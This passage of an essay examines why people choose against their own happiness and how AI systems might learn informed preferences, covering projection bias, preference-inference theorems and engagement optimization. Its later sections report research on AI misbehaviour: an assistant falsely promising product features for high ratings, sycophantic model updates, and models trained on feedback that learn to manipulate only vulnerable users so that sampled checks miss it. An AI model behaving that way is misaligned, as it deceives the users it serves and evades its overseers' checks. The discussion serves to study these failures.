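Some choices against happiness are harder to defend. The psychologists Hsee and Hastie reviewed such choices in 2006. *Why don't we choose what makes us happy?* (Bownds, 2006) reports that they distinguished people who predict their happiness wrongly from people who predict it and then fail to act on the prediction. People in the second group often follow a simple rule instead.

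One rule is not to waste anything. In a 1985 experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. When told that the trips were on the same weekend and that they couldn't return either ticket, over half chose Michigan.

Another rule is to take whatever is worth more. *4 Ways We Fail to Choose Happiness*, a summary of the review, describes a choice between a heart-shaped chocolate worth 50 cents and a cockroach-shaped one worth $2. In Hsee's experiment, more people chose the cockroach than thought they would enjoy it more.

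People also collect tokens without thinking about what the tokens can buy. Hsee and other colleagues let students choose between a short task that earned vanilla ice cream and a slightly longer one that earned pistachio, and most chose the short task. When the tasks instead earned 60 or 100 points, which students could exchange for the same ice creams, many more chose the longer task, although most preferred vanilla.

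In *Lay rationalism and inconsistency between predicted experience and decision* (2003), Hsee, Zhang and colleagues describe a tendency to base decisions on what seems rational, such as price or quantity, and to give too little weight to expected enjoyment. They call this tendency "lay rationalism" and regard it as an error. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people in such experiments may have cared about something besides enjoyment.

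The right explanation probably depends on what the person gets by following the rule. The points were useful only for buying ice cream, so a student who worked longer for a flavour they liked less gained nothing. Going to Michigan recovered none of the $150 the skiers had already spent. A higher salary is different because it can pay for a child's education or let someone leave a bad job later. A person who takes it and is less happy as a result may still be getting something they value.

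A rule can also be worth keeping even if it sometimes leads to a worse choice. Hsee and Hastie note that rules like "don't waste" help people resist impulses. Someone who dropped the rule whenever it seemed inconvenient might save less and end up unhappier. A person who grew up hungry may also hate waste for its own sake, so finishing a stale loaf might express a value, even though in someone else it is only a habit.

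### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked by stimulating their brains. Someone floating in its tank might seem to write a great novel or make a friend, and would believe it was all real. Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. People who refuse are not mispredicting their happiness, since in this example life in the machine is guaranteed to feel better.

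Some philosophers suspect that people refuse to enter the experience machine out of status quo bias, a preference for whatever they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by reversing the case. He asked students to imagine learning that they had always lived in such a machine, and then to decide whether to leave. About half wanted to stay when he told them nothing about their real lives, and about half when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The great majority wanted to stay when he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison.

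These answers suggest that familiarity matters and that few people want reality however bad it is. But they don't suggest that people care only about experience, because someone who did would have no reason to leave a pleasant life for an unknown one, and about half the students wanted to. Those who stayed rather than go to prison may also have valued reality, but not enough to accept years in a cell.

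Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent about half their life in a machine, so that neither life was the status quo. Most of Weijers's participants rejected the machine in Nozick's version, but opinion on the stranger was almost evenly divided. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that would improve people's experiences without cutting them off from the world. More people were willing to take the pill than to enter the machine, which suggests that people objected to losing touch with reality rather than to artificial pleasure.

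Eden Lin (2016) uses the experience machine to compare two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one real and one in the machine. If the real life is better for the person living it, well-being can't depend on experience alone. Lin argues that asking whether people would plug in is the wrong way to use the example, because they may refuse for reasons unrelated to their own good, such as a duty to their children. Familiarity also matters less in Lin's comparison, because nobody has to decide whether to leave the life they have.

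Even then, it isn't obvious what is wrong with the machine. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, points out that the events people in it care about aren't happening, and that they don't know the truth about their own lives. A mother might have lost touch with her children, who are flourishing because of how she raised them. If the events matter in themselves, their success is good for her even if she never hears of it. But she gains nothing until she finds out if what matters is knowing the truth about her life. A theory based on desires favours the first answer, unless she also wants to know.

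A hedonist can accept all of these survey results, because the surveys measure what people want and hedonism is a theory of what is good for them. People might want real friendships and still be no better off for having them. But the hedonist can't explain refusing the experience machine as miswanting, because someone who refuses it isn't wrong about how it would feel. To call the refusal a mistake, a hedonist needs a separate argument that only feelings matter.

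### Loewenstein, Ubel and Kahneman

Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, ask how governments could tell whether a policy that steers people away from common errors has helped them. Governments can't judge this by people's choices, because that assumes people are better off with whatever they choose. But Loewenstein and Ubel also reject moment-to-moment happiness as the sole standard, because people adapt emotionally to conditions they would still give up a great deal to escape. The dialysis patients in Riis's study were in about as good a mood as healthy people, so judging by mood alone would imply that a cure for kidney failure was worth very little to them.

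They conclude that policymakers need both kinds of evidence and should decide case by case how to combine them. This avoids the worst results of either standard, but someone still has to decide how much each should count when they conflict, as they do if Mira sees her figures and still wants A.

Kahneman, who did the most to revive experienced utility, also came to doubt it as a complete standard. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he wrote that an account of well-being must consider both what people want and how they feel as they live. In a 2018 interview, he said that people don't seem to want to maximize happiness as he had defined it, and that they want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives. He still thought society should try to reduce suffering. UCLA Anderson Review's *The unhappy quest for a happiness index* describes this as giving up on happiness and asks whether scientists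 have mistaken people's real aims for errors.

Kahneman's change of mind gives limited support to informed preferences as a target. People who want to be satisfied with their lives can mispredict what will satisfy them, as the home buyers did. And a person in severe pain will usually want what would make them feel better.

### Tell the person and ask again

An assistant can often distinguish miswanting from a considered trade-off by telling the person what each option is likely to feel like and seeing whether they still want the same thing. For Mira, this disclosure test would have three steps:

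1. Tell her that people like her average 6 in job A and 7 in job B, what their days are like, and how uncertain the figures are.
2. Ask which job she would want if those figures were right for her.
3. If she still wants A, ask what makes it worth the lost happiness.

If she switches to B, her want for A depended on her forecast, and she was miswanting. If she still wants A because the work is more worthwhile, she has made a trade-off, and the figures don't show that it is a mistake. Adler's surveys are the closest evidence on how people would respond, since they specify how happy each life is. But the respondents didn't already want one of the lives beforehand, so the surveys don't measure how often a corrected forecast changes someone's mind.

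The second step matters because Mira may keep wanting A only because she doesn't believe the figures. She may think that most people in such jobs are less ambitious than she is, and she may be right, since individuals can differ from the average. If she doubts the figures, she and the assistant disagree about a fact, and her choice doesn't yet show what she would give up happiness for. Asking her to suppose that she is an average case may not help if she can't seriously imagine being one.

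A want can also pass the test and still be a mistake. The skiers already knew that they would enjoy Wisconsin more, so telling them again would change nothing. They need to hear that the $100 is gone either way. Mira might similarly want A because it pays more, without having anything to spend the money on. The third step is meant to catch this, but people are good at inventing reasons afterwards, and she may have only just thought of her answer.

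The assistant could vary the figures to test how firm her reason is. Suppose worthwhile work matters to her as much as two points of happiness. She should then choose A at 6, be undecided if A fell to 5, and choose B if A fell to 4. If she would take A even at 2, she may be following a rule without weighing anything, or she may regard the work as a calling that no amount of happiness could replace. The assistant may not be able to tell which from her answers alone.

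If she switches, that isn't conclusive either. A precise score can make happiness seem more important than it did before, especially if there is no score for worthwhile work. The assistant could reduce this problem by describing the work as carefully as the feelings, but it can't remove every effect of presentation.

Finally, Mira might keep A because its salary would pay for her brother's medical care. She knows what she is giving up and why, so she isn't miswanting. But it is odd to conclude that A is better for her, since she seems to be sacrificing some of her own good for his. A hedonist can easily call this a sacrifice, but it is hard to do so on a theory that counts all her informed preferences as part of her good. The assistant can write her acceptance letter without settling whether A is better for her, but a developer who wants the assistant to promote each user's own good can't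 avoid the question.

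## Whether a system can learn what people would want

Telling Mira the figures and asking her again works only if the assistant has good figures and can ask her. A system that learns from people's past choices starts without the figures or a way to ask. It has to infer both people's values and their mistakes from those choices, and many combinations of values and mistakes lead to the same choice.

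### Projecting present tastes

Economists have given one forecasting error an exact form. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. They write the forecast as a weighted average:

predicted utility = (1 − a) × utility under future tastes + a × utility under present tastes

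The weight a lies between 0 and 1. At 0 people forecast correctly, and at 1 they expect their tastes never to change.

Suppose Mira is bored in her current work. With her present tastes, the excitement of job A would feel like a 10 and the steady routine of job B like a 5. After a few months she would be used to either job, and would average 6 in A and 7 in B. If a is 0.5, her forecasts are:

Job A: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8

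Job B: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6

Nora has no projection bias and really would average 8 in job A and 6 in job B. She makes the same forecasts as Mira and takes the same job. A third person, Omar, has a mild bias that lowers his forecast for job A, so he will like it even more than he expects.

| | Bias (a) | Under present tastes | Lived happiness | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 0.5 | A 10, B 5 | A 6, B 7 | A 8, B 6 |
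| Nora | 0 | Makes no difference | A 8, B 6 | A 8, B 6 |
| Omar | 0.25 | A 5, B 9 | A 9, B 5 | A 8, B 6 |

A system that saw only these three people's choices could not tell them apart, and asking for their forecasts would not help. Yet job A is wrong for Mira, if happiness is all she wants from it, and right for Nora and Omar.

Observing people in different states helps a system learn what they would want. In their snack experiment, Read and van Leeuwen varied how hungry workers were when choosing a snack and how hungry they could expect to be when it was delivered. The table shows how many picked an unhealthy snack.

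| | Hungry at delivery | Full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Hungry workers who expected to be full chose fewer unhealthy snacks than those who expected to be hungry, so they foresaw the direction of the change. But they still chose more than workers who were full both times. If we treat the percentages as a rough measure of utility, *a* is about 0.3 for the hungry workers and 0.4 for the full ones. A mug experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe gives a similar figure. Owners wanted $6.37 on average for their mug, buyers offered $1.85, and owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93. That makes *a* about 0.46, although the owners were predicting other people's tastes.

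Loewenstein and colleagues state openly that the snack calculation assumes the workers whose hunger was the same both times showed their true preferences. That assumption seems reasonable, but someone who thinks hungry people always overrate crisps would reject it, and the four percentages can't settle the disagreement.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They model a person as a reward function, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which includes all the person's biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. They then suppose that a system knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

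Even complete data on a person's behaviour would fit every reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs whatever the person does. Watching the person for longer therefore can't rule out any of these pairs.

A scientist would normally respond by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that these three accounts of Mira are close to the simplest possible:

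- She values nothing, and just behaves as she does.
- She values each thing she does because she does it, and never makes a mistake.
- She dislikes each thing she does, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these accounts needs little more than a description of Mira's behaviour. A realistic account of her values and biases needs much more detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for wine and for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this makes the realistic account longer. They also show that any realistic account has a counterpart of about the same length, in which Mira wants the opposite of everything and acts against those wants.

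Nobody would believe that Mira hates everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. People can't have learned these from behaviour alone, so developers have to build them into the system. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will be sufficient.

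The theorem is less damaging than it first looks, since any sensible developer would exclude the three absurd accounts. But excluding them doesn't settle whether a user is like Mira or like Nora, because both are ordinary people with ordinary values. Any assumption strong enough to distinguish them would have to be about how much people project their tastes, which is a question for psychology.

A system could also look at how people reach their decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker while holding a strong hand. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. Anyone who could follow her reasoning would know what she wanted, but human reasoning is much harder to inspect than a program. An assistant could ask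 Mira how she arrived at her 8, and if she mentions only how bored she is at the moment, that is some evidence of projection. But people's explanations of their own wants can be wrong, as they were when people said that urgency made them want help with an email.

### Building biases into the model

If psychologists know how people go wrong, developers can include that error in the model a system fits to people's choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and giving in to temptation. Their system is given the route a person walks through a small town to find lunch. It compares many combinations of what the person likes, what they believe about which places are open, how heavily they discount delayed rewards and how randomly they act, to find which best explain the route.

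For example, someone walking towards a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes into it. The system infers either that they act very erratically or that they prefer the café but failed to foresee the temptation. Someone else takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. This person may know that they would give in to temptation, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

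In another test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The system estimated a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts, because they had chosen them more often, and could only treat the detour as random. When 50 people saw the same three routes, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

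That 54% had a margin of error of 7 points, so the human judges were close to evenly split, and the system's 59% was a cautious answer to an ambiguous case. The judges were the standard because there was no other way to check what the imaginary diner wanted. Evans and colleagues thus adopted the judges' normative assumptions, in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms. They list finding a different standard as a priority for later work.

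The doughnut example also shows that a wrong model of human error can do more than make a system less certain. The system whose model left out temptation inferred the opposite preference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Milli and colleagues (2017) for the warning that a wrong model of what people value can lead to "disastrous decisions with high confidence".

Including the right bias is not enough if its strength is wrong. Suppose a system knows Mira's forecasts and also knows how each job would feel with her present tastes. It can then rearrange the projection formula to estimate her lived happiness:

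lived happiness = (forecast − a × value under present tastes) / (1 − a)

The answer depends on the value of a that the developers chose.

| Assumed a | Estimate for job A | Estimate for job B | Happier job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | A |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.4 | A |
| 0.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 | B |

The recommendation changes at 0.4, in the middle of the rough estimates from the snacks and mugs. Those estimates are also averages, and people presumably differ. If Nora had the same present tastes as Mira and the system assumed 0.5 for everyone, it would steer her from a job where she would average 8 to one where she would average 6.

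For some experiences, the projection bias formula corrects forecasts in the wrong direction. Loewenstein and colleagues note that people seem to expect to get used to noise, when it tends to irritate them more over time. If someone were too optimistic about living in a flat beside a motorway, a system that assumed projection bias would make their forecast even more optimistic.

### Asking someone who already has the job

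All these methods try to infer Mira's lived happiness from her own forecasts and choices. It may be easier to ask people who already do the job how happy they are. Psychologists call this surrogation, and *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested how well it works.

In the first experiment, female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, some saw the man's photograph and a short profile. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. All of them forecast their own enjoyment. Time (2009) reports that forecasts based on the other woman's rating were 49% closer to the enjoyment the students later reported. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* adds that the students received the missing information after making their forecast,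 so both groups went into the date with the same information.

In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story, supposedly so that a peer could judge their personality. All received the same unflattering verdict. Forecasts by students who had seen only how an earlier student felt about that verdict were 63% more accurate than forecasts by students who had read the full personality descriptions.

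The first experiment was small, with 25 women in the published comparison. A speed date and a brief insult are also over quickly, and people probably react to them in fairly similar ways. A further experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson suggests why reports help. Participants forecast how they would feel when they were to receive a prize and then do a tedious task. Those who knew what the prize was forecast badly, because they imagined the prize and forgot the task. Those who saw a report from someone who had been through both made accurate forecasts. A report from someone in job A would likewise include the effect of the commute and the dull meetings, even if Mira didn't think to ask about them.

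People doubt that other people's reports can help them predict what they will enjoy. After the speed dates, 84% of the women thought a profile would help them predict how much they would enjoy a future date better than another woman's rating would. A report for the National Science Foundation on later studies found that people in a Korean sample similarly neglected others' reports. It also found that people trusted friends' reports more than strangers', although both were equally useful.

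An assistant could not show Mira only a number and hide what job A is, so it matters how people use a report when they also have a description. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, asked several hundred people, mostly students, to imagine having kidney disease and to predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read a description of dialysis, others learned only that ten people with the condition averaged 6.5, and a third group got both. Predictions were highest among people who had only the number, lowest among those who had only the description, and in between among those who had both. Even the people who had only the number predicted that they would be less happy than the patients were.

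Walsh and Ayton count this as an error, but they couldn't find out how happy their respondents would really have been, and took the patients' average as the right answer. Someone with good reason to think they differ from the patients would be right to adjust that average, but if most people adjust it downwards, they can't all be right.

How much Mira should rely on other people's reports depends on how much people differ. Suppose lived happiness in each job varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while her own forecasts miss by a standard deviation of 2. One stranger's report would then miss her experience by about 2.1 points, which is no better than her own guess. The average of many reports would miss by 1.5. If the two kinds of error are independent, the best estimate gives the average a weight of 64% and her forecast the other 36%:

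Job A: 0.64 × 6 + 0.36 × 8 ≈ 6.7

Job B: 0.64 × 7 + 0.36 × 6 ≈ 6.6

A well-designed system would therefore rate the jobs as nearly tied, even though Mira would be a point happier in B. If it had evidence that nearly everybody overrates jobs like A, it could discount her forecast further and rank B first. People who hated job A may also have left, so a survey of current staff may make it look better than it would be for a newcomer. The reports are still useful to Mira before she accepts, because they reduce her forecast of a two-point advantage for A to almost nothing.

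Reports from people who have lived through something also differ from other people's guesses about how Mira would feel. In *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* (Barkan, 2024), participants planned whether to accept a second gamble if they won or lost the first, then decided again after seeing the result. After a win they were more cautious than they had planned, and after a loss they took more risks. In the first study, these shifts reversed when participants decided for a close friend. These were decisions about risk rather than forecasts of feeling, but they suggest that an onlooker's errors don't simply match those of the person concerned. A system trained on people's guesses about each other would learn the onlookers' errors too.

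### Predictions from language models

Language models are trained on many accounts of how people's lives go, so they might predict how Mira would fare without a new survey. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested four models on 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models predicted each person's reported life satisfaction from World Values Survey data such as age, education, employment and health. Their predictions were somewhat accurate, but more so in some countries than in others.

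*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* repeated the exercise in September 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models' predictions largely preserved the differences between social and economic groups, but varied much less from person to person than the real answers did. The researchers turned off extended reasoning for three of the models, so these results may understate what current systems can do.

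A model that compresses its predictions toward the average will do well on most people and badly on unusual ones, who may have the most to gain from advice that suits them. It may also underestimate a real difference between two jobs so much that the difference seems too small to mention.

The models in these tests also had an easier task than answering Mira's question. They predicted how satisfied people are with the lives they already have, and some of the facts they were given, such as how free a person feels, are close to being measures of well-being themselves. Mira wants to know what would change if she took one job instead of the other. People in jobs like A may be less happy because of the work, or because restless people apply for such jobs. A model could predict their answers perfectly and still be wrong about how the job would affect her. To test whether a model can predict that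 effect, researchers would have to record its predictions before people changed jobs and compare them with what those people reported afterwards. The survey answers also measured life satisfaction rather than how people's days feel.

Some researchers have used language models to let people talk to possible future selves. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 192 people aged 18 to 28 described a decision they were facing, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. A control group imagined the future with some guidance. The others talked to avatars of themselves 30 years older, with an aged face and a copy of their voice, who had supposedly lived with the decision. Some met an avatar for only one option, and some met one for each. The last group met both of these and a third avatar, who had followed a path that the system suggested,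 such as becoming a professor of bioengineering.

People who met one avatar tended to move towards the option it represented. Those who met both moved towards each option about equally, and the third avatar led more people to adopt the new option. Participants said they valued hearing about achievements, satisfaction and purpose more than emotional closeness or a realistic face.

This resembles Russell's suggestion of showing people films of their possible lives, and it shares the weakness of a film. The system built each avatar from the participant's own answers about the career, family and finances they hoped for. Mira's avatar from job A would therefore tend to repeat her forecast back to her in her own voice. If the avatars had conveyed what each life is like, some should have put people off, so a general shift towards the option shown looks more like persuasion than information. Poonsiriwong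 and colleagues call the avatars simulations, not prophecies, and want users to treat them as prompts for reflection. People can still benefit from being shown an option they had overlooked, even if the avatar is inaccurate.

### Letting raters see the outcome

Developers can also ask for feedback at a different time. In ordinary training, raters judge an answer as soon as they have read it, so they have to guess how things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the assistant can influence this guess. If a shopping assistant falsely tells a customer that a television has the 8K screen they need, the customer rates the assistant highly before discovering the error. Training then rewards the assistant for creating false expectations.

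Their alternative, hindsight simulation, adds a step before the rating:

1. The user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as buying a television.
2. A separate model of the world simulates what happens next, for example that the television lacks the feature.
3. The rater sees this outcome and then rates the assistant.
4. Developers train the assistant on these ratings in the usual way.

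Even an imperfect simulation can remove the incentive to mislead. Its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant can't get a better rating by making the user more hopeful.

Liang and colleagues trained small open models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and courses, using a larger language model to simulate the user, the rater and the world. In the shopping tests, the score was −1 if the user bought a product without the required feature, 0 if the user bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1. Satisfaction rose during training on immediate feedback while this score fell below zero, but both rose during training on hindsight feedback.

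They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two assistants. Each person had to find a product with a particular feature. Participants rated the assistant after shopping, and again after learning whether their purchase had the feature. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
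| Rating straight away (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were about equally popular at first, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the second. Training on shopping alone also made the model somewhat more truthful on general tests, while training on immediate feedback made it slightly worse on most of them.

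This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but it isn't evidence about miswanting. The researchers told participants what to look for, so nobody had to predict how much they would enjoy an 8K screen. Participants were disappointed because the assistant had made false statements, which a fact about the product corrected. Mira's assistant, by contrast, may have told her nothing false about job A.

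Applying hindsight simulation to Mira's choice would require the world model to simulate how a year in each job feels. If it had learned about jobs like A mainly from people who were looking forward to them, it would predict a happy year, and the rater would approve of an assistant that recommended A. The independence that stops the assistant from exploiting the simulation would not correct an error that the simulation shares with Mira. Real feedback a year later would avoid this problem but would depend on her memory. Liang and colleagues also accept that a single simulated outcome may be too simple when consequences unfold in several stages over a long time, as they do in a career.

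### Learning the facts and learning the response

An informed preference depends on what the options are like and how the person would value them. There is much better evidence that a system can learn the first. Surveys and reports from people who have lived with an option can show roughly how it feels to most people, and where people are fairly alike, a system can predict their feelings better than they can themselves. This doesn't require inferring anyone's values, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't prevent it. The system still has to assume that people report their feelings more or less correctly.

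What Mira makes of the facts is harder to infer. Let w be the extra value she places on the work in job A, measured in points of happiness. She chooses A if

(expected happiness in A − expected happiness in B) + w > 0

When she expected happiness of 8 from A and 6 from B, she would have chosen A for any w greater than −2, so we can't tell from that choice whether she cares only about happiness (w = 0) or also about the work (w = 2, say). If she knew the happiness she would actually experience, 6 from A and 7 from B, she would choose A only if w were greater than 1, so a single choice made with those figures would tell us which of the two is true.

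It would do so only if she believed the figures. Walsh and Ayton's respondents moved part of the way towards what they read, and Mira might do the same and now expect 7 in A and 6.5 in B. If she still chose A, her choice would show only that w is greater than −0.5, but a system that assumed she had accepted the figures would wrongly conclude that the work was worth more than a point of happiness to her. The assistant therefore has to ask what she now expects as well as what she now wants.

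A system that can't ask a person what she would want would have to predict her answer. In principle, it could learn to do this from people who faced similar decisions, if developers recorded what those people wanted before and after being told how each option usually feels. The well-being surveys did not involve decisions, and the shopping experiment assigned people their goals. The study of future selves recorded changes of mind, but about lives that a language model had made up. So there is little evidence yet on how well a system could predict an informed preference that the person has never expressed.

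Better data would help most with choices like Mira's, where w stays about the same whichever job she takes. If she were deciding whether to have a child, w might be low now and high after she had one, and a system could predict both values correctly without learning which one to use.

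## What happens when systems optimize each target

A system can learn something about what is good for Mira from her clicks, ratings and reported moods. But once it chooses its actions to raise one of these measures, the measure can rise while Mira's life gets worse. Researchers have seen this happen with clicks and ratings, both in products and in experiments. For informed preferences and lived happiness, the failures are mostly predictions. Developers have far less experience optimizing those targets, so the lack of observed failures is only weak evidence that they are safer.

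### Posts that people can't stop reading

A host who sees guests empty a bowl of crisps may refill it, even though the guests were hoping someone would take it away. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that social media platforms can make the same mistake even if their only aim is to benefit users. They model a platform that has this aim but can observe only how long users stay.

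In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful side's preferences as what the user really wants. Each post hooks the impulsive side with probability p, and the user then moves on to the next post automatically. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and q is the probability, after each post, that it still wants more. Every post also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The expected results of a visit are:

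posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts the user wants to see, and the second covers those they view after they have had enough. If the net benefit is negative, the thoughtful side avoids the platform altogether. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five posts on average.

| Chance that a post hooks the user (p) | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
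|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A platform that maximized viewing would stop at ten posts, where the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when the platform can change only p. But the platform could also reach ten posts by offering material that stays interesting for longer. With q at 0.9 and p at 0, the user views ten posts and gains 10. Both visits last ten posts, so the length of a visit doesn't show whether the platform has helped the user.

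Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit for only some content. Gripping posts may also be more worthwhile, in which case viewing and benefit rise together for a while before diverging.

None of these users is miswanting. When they deliberate, they correctly predict what a visit will be worth, but they then stay too long on impulse. They would be helped by a different feed rather than a more accurate forecast.

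Real users seem to want different feeds when asked. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media became no less happy, and some became happier. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants preferred the interview feed to a baseline feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. When people described what they wanted through a structured manual procedure instead, they were almost evenly split. What people say they want therefore depends on how they are asked.

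*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, recommends ranking by stated preferences to complement engagement rather than replace it. That seems reasonable given the evidence so far, since people can prefer a feed without being happier after months of using it.

### Flattery that users reward

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its ChatGPT model GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter users, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this reward had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

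Before release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, no test before release measured sycophancy, and the users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI trusted the users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

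*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, first reported in a 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more inclined to use it again.

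The experiment measured intentions right after the conversation, so it doesn't show that anyone lost a friend. Some participants may even have been right not to apologize. But when Cheng and colleagues gave the models 2,000 posts whose writers an online community had judged to be in the wrong, the responses still sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot felt better after conversations than users of the neutral one. But they ended up less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although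 they spent just as much time with them. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

These 500 people had just tried the flatterer, so they probably knew how the next conversation would feel. If they were miswanting, they were wrong about how the flatterer would affect the rest of their social life, which nobody asked them to predict. The drop of 0.19 points is also small. The study shows that people choose something with a hidden downside. That is a reason to tell them about the downside, but they might still choose the flatterer.

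The newest experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), gave people everyday tasks and one of four versions of an assistant. When a user pushed back on factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly differently from the ordinary one. This complicates the idea that users want as much flattery as they can get. Perhaps users dislike blunt contradiction more than they enjoy extra praise, and an accurate assistant that disagreed more politely might lose less of their approval.

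Clearer signs of miswanting come from people who regretted taking an assistant's help. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) reports an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me". If they had expected to be glad they sent the message, this was a case of miswanting.

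Most users who came to believe in a conspiracy with Claude's encouragement expressed no regret. Hindsight training, which asks users for their rating later, would not reveal the problem, because they would still approve. An informed preference would at least count against the advice, since it rested on a falsehood. Sharma and colleagues add that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, which need not be a mistake.

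Training on such ratings can teach a model to manipulate particular users, which is worse than general flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have missed the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the result shows that training can produce this behavior, but not how often it happens in products.

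Someone who favours immediate preferences can reply that ratings remain useful as one signal among several. OpenAI still values thumbs-down data because a low rating usually means something went wrong. Problems start when a system treats approval as its only aim.

### Relief now and companionship later

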